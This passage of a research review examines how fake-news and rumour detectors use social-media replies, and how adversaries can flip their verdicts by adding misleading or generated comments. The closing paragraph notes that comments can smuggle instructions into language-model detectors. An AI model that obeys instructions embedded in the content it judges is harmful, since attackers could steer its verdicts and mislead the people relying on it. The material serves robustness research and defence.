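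In *RumorGuard*, Xia and Jia (2026) used a similar design with models that also read the post. They set a series of deadlines and gave each model only the comments posted before each one. On Twitter15, Twitter16 and two Weibo datasets, accuracy was relatively low with the post alone and rose substantially as comments arrived. But on Twitter16, three of the models got slightly worse after 12 hours, which Xia and Jia attribute to noise in the later comments.

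Both papers plot their results as curves without listing the values. *Exploiting User Comments for Early Detection of Fake News* (Nan, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives exact scores, but by the share of the final thread available instead of by time. The researchers sorted the comments on each test item by date and gave the detectors the first 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them. DualEmo is a detector that uses the emotions in a post and its comments, and the CAS-FEND teacher is the researchers' own model that reads comments.

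| Macro F1 | Weibo-21, 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | GossipCop, 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualEmo | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.783 | 0.825 | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| dEFEND | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| CAS-FEND teacher | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.871 | 0.911 | 0.919 |

The teacher's score rose by 2.4 points on Weibo-21 and 7.7 on GossipCop when it received all of the comments instead of a quarter of them. Some of the later comments on GossipCop may repeat the fact-check that supplied the label. Removing every comment posted after the fact-check would show how much of the gain depends on those comments.

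On the other hand, the scores at 25% may be too low. Nan and colleagues describe shortening only the test threads, so detectors trained on complete threads had to judge incomplete ones. Training them on short threads might recover some of the loss.

Gu and colleagues tested even earlier stages, using the first 10% and the first 30% of the interactions with each article. PSGT is a newer graph model than Bi-GCN. BREAK reads an article's text and images but not its comments.

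| Accuracy (%) | PolitiFact, 10% | PolitiFact, 30% | GossipCop, 10% | GossipCop, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN, with early spread | 66.1 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| PSGT, with early spread | 86.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| BERT, article only | 78.4 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| BREAK, article only | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

On PolitiFact, Bi-GCN with the first 10% of the interactions was 12 points less accurate than BERT with no interactions. PSGT did much better, but was only about as accurate as BREAK, which uses only the article. At this stage, a good model of the article can be as accurate as one that also uses the discussion.

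Measuring earliness as a percentage of a thread is awkward because nobody knows in advance how long the thread will become. After ten replies, a moderator can't tell whether it is nearly finished or has barely started. Deadlines in hours, like those of Xia and Jia, are closer to real use.

### Learning from replies to old posts

Nan and colleagues designed CAS-FEND to use comments in training but not in operation. It has two models:

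1. The teacher reads old news items together with their comments. It uses co-attention, as dEFEND does, and also measures the emotions in the comments.
2. The student reads only the news text. One part of it predicts the emotions that the comments would express.
3. Training pushes the student towards the correct labels and towards the teacher's internal vectors.
4. The student then judges new items on its own.

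The student's training objective is

loss = L_label + α · (w₁ · L_semantic + w₂ · L_emotion + w₃ · L_overall)

L_label measures errors in the verdicts. The other three terms measure the distance between the student's and teacher's vectors for the meaning of the text, the emotions, and the two combined. α sets how strongly the teacher guides the student, and the weights w adapt during training.

With a chronological split, the student scored a macro F1 of 0.795 on Weibo-21 and 0.843 on GossipCop. ENDEF, the best existing model that reads only the news, scored 0.770 and 0.830, while the teacher with all the comments scored 0.818 and 0.919. The student therefore closed about half of the gap between ENDEF and the teacher on Weibo-21, but only about 15% of it on GossipCop.

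Without any comments, the student essentially matches the best of the comment-reading detectors given a quarter of the comments. It does outperform them, as the researchers report, but only slightly. On Weibo-21 it scored 0.7950 to dEFEND's 0.7944, a smaller difference than a single test item would typically make. On GossipCop it scored 0.8434 to the teacher's 0.8421.

The old comments' contribution is less clear. Removing any one of the three kinds of guidance lowered the student's score by 1.3 to 1.9 points, but the other two remained in place. Nan and colleagues also used the teacher to guide existing models. BERT improved by 1.3 points on Weibo-21 and 1.7 on GossipCop, while ENDEF, which is designed to rely less on names, hardly changed on either.

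The student also did well on new items from a working detection system, where real news outnumbered fake news by about 12 to 1 and the items had no comments yet. Its macro F1 was 3.9 points higher than BERT's, though company rules prevented the researchers from publishing the actual scores.

### Replies written by a language model

*Let Silence Speak* (Nan, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, presents GenFEND, which is meant to imitate readers who rarely comment. It combines two genders, five age groups and three levels of education into 30 user profiles. A language model writes one comment on each news item as each user.

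GenFEND turns the comments into vectors and averages them within each group, such as all women or all users over 65. It also measures how much the groups differ. It then weights the groups according to the news text and passes the result to an existing detector. The table shows macro F1 with and without GenFEND.

| Detector | Weibo-21, without | Weibo-21, with | GossipCop, without | GossipCop, with |
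|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news only | 0.763 | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.846 |
| ENDEF, news only | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.830 | 0.840 |
| dEFEND, with real comments | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.867 | 0.890 |
| CAS-FEND teacher, with real comments | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.919 | 0.925 |

BERT gained the most, and the CAS-FEND teacher, which already had real comments, gained very little. The improvement for dEFEND on GossipCop is doubtful, because the same group's CAS-FEND paper had reported 0.897 for dEFEND alone, higher than the 0.890 it reached here with GenFEND.

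*DELL* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) simulates a whole discussion of a news article. Each synthetic user has seven attributes, including income and political leaning. A language model writes these users' comments on the article, has them answer each other and chooses which exchanges they join. It then performs six side tasks and explains its answers. In four of them, it identifies the article's emotions, framing and propaganda techniques, and looks up the people and things the article mentions on Wikipedia. In the other two, it judges the comments' stance and whether one text responds to another. Each task feeds a separate graph network, and ChatGPT combines the networks' verdicts.

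On a two-label version of PHEME, the best version of DELL had a macro F1 of 0.820, compared with 0.799 for the strongest rival. On LLM-mis, a dataset that includes misinformation written by language models, it scored 0.928, compared with 0.888. The test sets were probably small, because every micro F1 score on these two datasets is a whole percentage, which would fit 100 test items each. The lead on PHEME may therefore amount to two posts.

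The researchers also gradually removed comments at test time, and DELL's performance on LLM-mis barely changed. They conclude that DELL benefits greatly from as few as 10% of the comments. But performance would also barely change if the comments contributed little. The removed comments were all generated, so the test doesn't show how DELL copes with a shortage of real ones.

### What can generated replies add?

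A real reply can report something that isn't in the post, such as a new video from an actor who is supposedly dead. A generated reply contains no new observation of the world. It can be written as

G = f(P, K, r)

where P is the post, K is what the generator learned in training and r is a set of random choices. To someone who already had P and K, G would reveal nothing more about whether the post is true. A small classifier has P but not K, so generated replies can pass some of the generator's knowledge on to it. They can also draw out details of the post that the classifier would miss. Finally, the classifier may learn regularities, for example that generated comments tend to sound outraged under the kinds of story that were usually false in the training data.

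One GenFEND experiment separates these possibilities quite well. Nan and colleagues had the language models that wrote the comments classify the news themselves, without any training on the task. With the news alone, macro F1 was 0.680 on Weibo-21 and 0.603 on GossipCop. With the models' own comments added, it rose to 0.740 and 0.657. The comments contained no outside information, so the models must have been able to infer or recall more than their first answers reflected.

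The generated text may not need to take the form of comments. Gu and colleagues compared GenFEND with ARG, a detector that uses a language model's reasoning about the news instead of generated comments. ARG's accuracy was 92.6% on PolitiFact, 85.2% on GossipCop and 90.8% on Weibo, compared with 89.9%, 85.0% and 91.0% for GenFEND. The CAS-FEND student, which uses no generated text, scored almost the same as BERT with GenFEND on the two datasets they share. Patterns learned from old comments may therefore be enough to produce a gain of this size.

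Nan and colleagues report that generated comments can be more useful than real ones. On Weibo-21, GenFEND with BERT had a macro F1 of 0.793 with generated comments and 0.781 with real ones. But GenFEND is designed to take comments from all 30 profiles, and the real commenters covered an average of only seven on Weibo-21 and three on GossipCop. The researchers filled the other slots with empty text. The CAS-FEND teacher, designed for real comments, scored higher with them than BERT did with generated ones.

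DELL gives mixed evidence on whether generated comments help. A simple graph network given the comments scored 0.790 on PHEME, slightly above the 0.779 of a DeBERTa model that read only the text. On LLM-mis it scored 0.854, below DeBERTa's 0.887. Wan and colleagues also tested DELL with only the side tasks about the news, and with only those about the comments. On PHEME, the news tasks scored 0.799 to 0.820 and the comment tasks 0.769 to 0.780. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, though, because the graph networks for both kinds of task contained the news and the comments.

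Other evaluations measure how realistic the comments are. In *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (2026), a language model rated 500 generated comments higher overall than real ones for relevance and for matching the user's profile. A comment can be relevant and match the user's profile without helping to show whether the news is true. Gu and colleagues found that 31.5% of their simulated comments on PolitiFact articles were negative, compared with a similar 36.1% of real ones. These similar percentages don't show that the negative comments appeared under the false articles.

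The generator's training data may also have included reports of whether a story turned out to be true. GossipCop's articles date from 2018 or earlier and Weibo-21's posts from March 2021 or earlier, and the language models that wrote GenFEND's comments came out later. Splitting the classifier's training data chronologically can't prevent this. A better test would use a generator trained only on text written before the test posts. If the gain disappeared, it probably came from information about the outcome in the original generator's training data.

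Gu and colleagues' system, AVOID, can bring in new information because some of its simulated users have access to fact-checking tools. With no real interactions, it reached 90.8% accuracy on PolitiFact and 89.3% on GossipCop, compared with 87.2% and 87.8% for BREAK. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the users with tools. These users may help more by retrieving evidence than by simulating a discussion, and if their tools search today's web, they could find the fact-check that supplied the label.

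Without outside information, generated commenters can be as credulous as real ones. One case GenFEND got wrong was a false story that a tutor in Guangzhou had sex with pupils as a reward for good English scores. The generated comments that Nan and colleagues show expressed shock and demanded punishment, but none expressed doubt that it had happened. The real comments they show were jokes, and the detector misclassified the story with both sets.

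## What happens when the replies are misleading?

Adding misleading replies to a thread is a direct test of whether a trained classifier relies on replies. The claim and the model stay the same, so a changed verdict must come from the change in context. Retraining a model without the post, by contrast, shows only that the replies are sufficient. Researchers usually report

attack success rate = (verdicts that were right before and wrong after) / (verdicts that were right before)

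A changed verdict can be reasonable. Suppose a health bureau reports no new cases of an illness, and someone replies that the hospital recorded 47. A reader with no other source might reasonably start to doubt the report. The test shows that the model relies on replies, but not that a careful person would have ignored them. An unchanged verdict is also hard to interpret, because a few new replies may not outweigh hundreds of existing ones.

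### How far scores fall

*CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) ran this test on Weibo 16, Weibo 20 and RumourEval 2019. In its threat model, an attacker can add comments but can't edit the post, and succeeds by turning a correct verdict into a wrong one in either direction. The researchers had language models write three kinds of misleading comment, which distorted facts, used faulty logic or manipulated emotions.

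The table gives macro F1 with the original comments, with misleading comments, and with misleading comments after the researchers trained the detector to resist them. Dual-CAN is a co-attention detector, like dEFEND. CogniDir is the researchers' own system, built on BERT.

| Dataset and comments | dEFEND | Dual-CAN | GenFEND | Qwen2.5-32B | CogniDir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo 16, original | 0.902 | 0.895 | 0.915 | 0.831 | 0.955 |
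| Weibo 16, misleading | 0.727 | 0.366 | 0.578 | 0.282 | 0.792 |
| Weibo 16, misleading, retrained | 0.745 | 0.578 | 0.867 | 0.716 | 0.945 |
| Weibo 20, original | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.892 | 0.823 | 0.936 |
| Weibo 20, misleading | 0.557 | 0.436 | 0.640 | 0.367 | 0.728 |
| Weibo 20, misleading, retrained | 0.585 | 0.580 | 0.761 | 0.541 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval, original | 0.648 | 0.628 | 0.662 | 0.553 | 0.822 |
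| RumourEval, misleading | 0.407 | 0.377 | 0.456 | 0.343 | 0.552 |
| RumourEval, misleading, retrained | 0.687 | 0.546 | 0.606 | 0.412 | 0.812 |

Every detector got worse, though by very different amounts. On Weibo 16, dEFEND lost 17.5 points and Dual-CAN lost 52.9, even though their original scores were almost the same. As in the toy case of the two classifiers, detectors with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much they rely on the replies.

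On Weibo 16, misleading comments reversed 36.4% of GenFEND's correct verdicts on real news and 47.9% of those on fake news.

It is less clear how much of the damage came from adding misleading comments and how much from the absence of honest ones. Tong and colleagues define the attack as adding comments to the originals, but they describe some test items as consisting exclusively of misleading comments. If the honest replies were missing, the attack was stronger than any that an ordinary user could carry out by posting.

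In a related experiment, the average attack success rate rose from 14.5% to 28.7% as the number of misleading comments increased from zero to three. The rate with no added comments should be zero by definition, so the 14.5% presumably includes some ordinary errors. The rise of about 14 points is therefore a better guide to the effect than the 28.7%.

Tong and colleagues don't report how their detector performs on the post alone. That comparison would be useful because misleading comments can't affect a detector that never reads them. Mu and colleagues found that BERT reached about 92% accuracy on both Weibo datasets from the post alone, with random splits. The samples differ, but 92% is far above every "misleading" score in the table. When an attack is likely, ignoring the comments may be better.

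### A language model's verdict can change by chance

Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that Tong and colleagues prompted without training it on the task, had the largest drop on Weibo 16, from 0.831 to 0.282. Labelling every item in that test set fake would score 0.278, so the model may have labelled nearly everything fake, although other errors could produce the same score.

Some of this drop depends on the model's temperature setting. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.2, which makes the model's choice of words slightly random. At temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable word, its score fell from 0.805 to 0.495, about the level of coin flips. That drop is still large, but much smaller than the one in the main experiments.

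Tong and colleagues consider their conclusions stable because the average difference between the two settings on Weibo 16 was only 0.004. But increases and decreases cancel out in that average, and the average size of the change across the four language models tested was about 0.08. Qwen's "retrained" score, which was 0.529 at temperature 0 instead of 0.716, is also puzzling because the paper says these models were not trained on the datasets.

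### Training on the attacks that work best

CogniDir's training gives more weight to the kinds of misleading comment that fool the detector most:

1. Train the detector on posts with equal shares of the three kinds.
2. Test it on three validation sets, each with only one kind of comment.
3. Compute a vulnerability score s for each kind from the detector's accuracy a and its confidence q, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels.
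4. Use the scores to set each kind's share of the comments in the next round, and repeat.

The two formulas are

s = −a · log q − (1 − a) · log(1 − q)

share of kind j = (s_j + 1) / (sum of s + 1 over the three kinds)

Early in training, the detector's validation accuracy was 0.82 when comments distorted facts, 0.69 when they used faulty logic and 0.59 when they used emotional manipulation. By the end, it was 0.90, 0.83 and 0.82. On the Weibo 16 test set, training raised macro F1 with misleading comments from 0.792 to 0.945, close to the 0.955 with the original comments.

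The shares may barely change, though. If q was 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three kinds at the start, their scores would be about 0.51, 0.64 and 0.69, and their shares 31%, 34% and 35%. Each post gets six misleading comments, so after rounding, each kind would still supply two. Yet when the researchers replaced the vulnerability scores with random ones, macro F1 on Weibo 16 dropped from 0.945 to 0.821. Such a small change in the mix seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

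The test sets are also small, with 182 items for Weibo 16, 296 for Weibo 20 and 55 for RumourEval. At CogniDir's accuracy, the margin of error is about three percentage points on each Weibo set and ten on RumourEval. Tong and colleagues ran CogniDir and GenFEND three times and got similar scores, but repeated training doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few test items.

A more serious limit is that the same three language models wrote misleading comments of the same three kinds for both training and testing. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test comments from other models or naturally occurring attacks.

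### Real comments from other articles

Attacks can use real comments as well as generated ones. An early system, Malcom (2020), generated misleading comments, and *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* cites a reported success rate of more than 93% for it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2024) instead used real comments from other articles in the same dataset. They expanded the work into a journal article in 2025.

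The researchers used real comments to attack dEFEND, RoBERTa and TextCNN, an older neural network, on PolitiFact and GossipCop. A single added comment reversed some correct verdicts. Their attacks matched or beat Malcom in nearly all cases. Real comments should also be harder to filter out than synthetic ones, which a program could identify with 99% accuracy.

Koren and colleagues did not pick comments at random, but chose ones that had already pushed a detector's verdict in the desired direction on the articles they originally accompanied. The results therefore show how vulnerable a detector is to a well-chosen comment, not how often a randomly chosen one would mislead it.

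dEFEND resisted the attacks better than RoBERTa, although both had accuracies above 80%. Koren and colleagues attribute this to dEFEND's specialised design. Its co-attention might make an unrelated comment count for less, but they didn't test that explanation. Attacks also worked better on articles that had no comments to begin with. A detector may therefore be easiest to mislead in the first minutes after a post appears, when an early warning would be most useful.

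### Does robust training make a model use the claim?

A detector that resists misleading comments could have learned to rely on the claim. It could also have learned to recognise the kinds of misleading comment it met in training, and either ignore them or predict the opposite of the verdict they suggest.

Reversal would work because a misleading comment must cast doubt on real news or vouch for fake news, so its stance is a clue to the label. In the CogniDir paper's examples, the generated comments under the health bureau's accurate report accuse the bureau of hiding cases, while one about a misleading appeal for help after an earthquake calls the appeal highly credible. A detector that learned to treat doubt as a sign of truth would do very well on a test with such comments.

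Some results fit this explanation. CogniDir's score on Weibo 20 rose from 0.936 with the original comments before training to 0.947 with misleading comments after training. In the same comparison on RumourEval, dEFEND's score rose from 0.648 to 0.687. Misleading comments shouldn't help more than the original ones unless the detector has learned something about how they relate to the label.

Tong and colleagues noticed a larger anomaly when they used Qwen alone to write the misleading comments. After training, CogniDir scored 0.924 on RumourEval, compared with 0.822 on the original comments. They suggest that the detector had partly learned to recognise Qwen's style, so they used three generators in the main experiments. Mixing generators makes style a weaker cue, but it doesn't stop a detector from concluding the opposite of what the comments say.

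The following tests would separate the three possibilities. The entries show what an idealised model of each type would do.

| Comments added after training | Uses the claim | Ignores familiar kinds of comment | Reverses comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, pointing to the wrong verdict | right | right | right |
| Generated, pointing to the right verdict | right | right | wrong |
| Misleading comments by real people | right | often wrong | unpredictable |

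The CogniDir experiments cover only the first row, where all three models look the same. The second row would be easy to add, since the same generators could write accurate comments in the same style. Koren and colleagues' attack could be used for the third. Even a model that passed all three tests might be using the claim's wording as a shortcut, so it would also need the test that pairs opposite claims with the same factual replies.

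A defence that never trains on misleading replies avoids part of the problem. In *SINCon*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to even out the influence of individual posts in a thread. During training, they hid either the most or the least influential 10% of posts and pushed the model to represent both versions much like the full thread. They then attached up to 50 generated replies to each rumour in the test set to try to get it labelled a non-rumour.

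| Accuracy | Twitter, original replies | Twitter, attacked | Weibo 16, original replies | Weibo 16, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 89.8% | 76.0% | 91.4% | 64.6% |
| Bi-GCN with the defence | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 87.0% |

The attack affected only rumours, which make up about half of Weibo 16. If the test set had the same mix, the 27-point loss means the added replies reversed the verdict on roughly half of the rumours. Fifty replies would be a small fraction of a typical thread in this dataset.

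The defended model had never trained on these generated replies, so it can't have learned their style or learned to reverse them. But it may still not have used the claim, because a model can resist a planted minority of replies while basing its verdict on the majority. The researchers measure influence by how many connections a post and its neighbours have, and the source post usually has many direct replies, so it would often be among the hidden posts. In that case, the training would teach the model to manage without the claim.

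### Prompting a language model with the thread

A language model could in principle do better by considering what each reply says about the claim. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 on Weibo 16 and on the false rumours and non-rumours from Twitter15 and Twitter16.

One accurate post reported a collision of 47 vehicles on a Chinese expressway. The comments included "My god!" and "Drive carefully". When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to judge the news from the comments, it classified the post as fake because they contained no concrete evidence. This is a poor reason, since people rarely post evidence when they comment on a true report. When the researchers asked whether the comments contained any rebuttals or conflicts, GPT-3.5 found none and classified the post as real.

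The change in wording also helped across the Weibo 16 dataset. For fake news, the full method had a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 98.5%. Without the question about conflicts, recall was 99.0% but precision fell to 87.8%, so about one in eight "fake" verdicts was wrong.

Long threads were a separate problem, because GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 100 comments. Liu and colleagues therefore split each thread into chronological batches of 100 comments and let the model refer back to its earlier answers. Accuracy then rose with the number of comments. The full method reached 94.0% accuracy on Twitter and 98.1% on Weibo 16, compared with 90.8% and 94.1% for the best trained detectors.

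The researchers removed items that GPT-3.5 could already verify when asked (18.8% of the Twitter data and 4.3% of Weibo 16) to reduce the risk of memorised outcomes. This is a sensible precaution, but a model that doesn't answer a direct question can still have learned something about the event.

Asking about rebuttals in the prompt is also a weakness, because it directs the model to the same cue that a replies-only classifier could learn from the data. That cue works well on these datasets, where few people dispute the non-rumours, but an attacker could add rebuttals to a true post. Liu and colleagues didn't test their method with misleading replies.

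### Newer language models

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that replies can help newer models too, but that more replies aren't always better. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that checks a thread's posts as they arrive and decides whether to wait for another or get a language model's verdict. The network learned from 50 labelled threads, using examples of when the language model's answer became correct and when later posts made it wrong.

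| Macro F1 of GPT-4o mini | First post only | With the stopping network | Share of posts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 0.604 | 0.646 | 21% |
| Twitter | 0.535 | 0.702 | 53% |
| BEARD, a dataset for early detection | 0.445 | 0.546 | 55% |
| Twitter-COVID-19 | 0.578 | 0.586 | 37% |

GPT-4o mini also did better with the stopping network than when it read everything posted before a fixed deadline. Zeng and colleagues note that irrelevant or distracting posts can make a model abandon a correct verdict. The stopping network limits this problem but doesn't teach the language model to tell good replies from bad ones, so it would offer little protection if the misleading replies came first. Its timing was also unstable. Across five runs, the share of posts read on Twitter had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

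A newer model can also start from a strong bias towards one answer. Tao, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction*, tested DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus with basic prompts on five PHEME events. DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified 16% to 42% of the rumours and 78% to 92% of the non-rumours. Qwen-Plus correctly identified 87% to 94% of the rumours but 19% to 35% of the non-rumours.

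Despite these opposite biases, the two models distinguished rumours from non-rumours about equally well. Their balanced accuracy, averaged over the five events, was 56% for DeepSeek-V3 and 59% for Qwen-Plus, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy may be low partly because PHEME's rumours include true claims, so a model that labels only false claims as rumours would miss many of them.

Tao and colleagues got better results by feeding the language model's estimates into a graph network. The language model reads each chain of posts from the source post down to a reply and estimates the probability that the source is a rumour. The graph network then combines these estimates with the structure of the thread. Adding DeepSeek-V3's estimates to Bi-GCN, a graph network, raised its accuracy from 82.4% to 84.2% on PHEME and from 96.3% to 98.8% on Weibo 16. The PHEME training and test sets shared events,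 so these gains may not carry over to new ones. The tests also included no misleading replies.

Smaller trained models can still classify individual replies better, as one did on RumourEval 2019. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a trained RoBERTa classified Reddit responses to misinformation with a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without task-specific training. Most of the gap came from replies that expressed belief only implicitly. A model that misses implicit belief may rate a thread as more sceptical than it is.

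None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which may be much better at weighing the replies in a thread. *LongSocialBench* (2026) can measure part of that ability. It uses multiple-choice questions about long discussions and includes controls against surface shortcuts. Independent verifiers gave the same answers as the question writers for 91% of 1,553 candidate questions. But a model could understand every position in a discussion and still classify a false statement as true if nobody in the thread contradicts it.

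Language models also have a weakness that older classifiers lack. In their survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain that a language model receives its instructions and the material it must judge as one stream of text. A comment can therefore contain instructions for the model as well as misleading claims. They found relatively little research on attacks against detectors that use language models. They conclude that improving the underlying model is not enough, and recommend keeping instructions separate from untrusted text and testing the whole system under attack.
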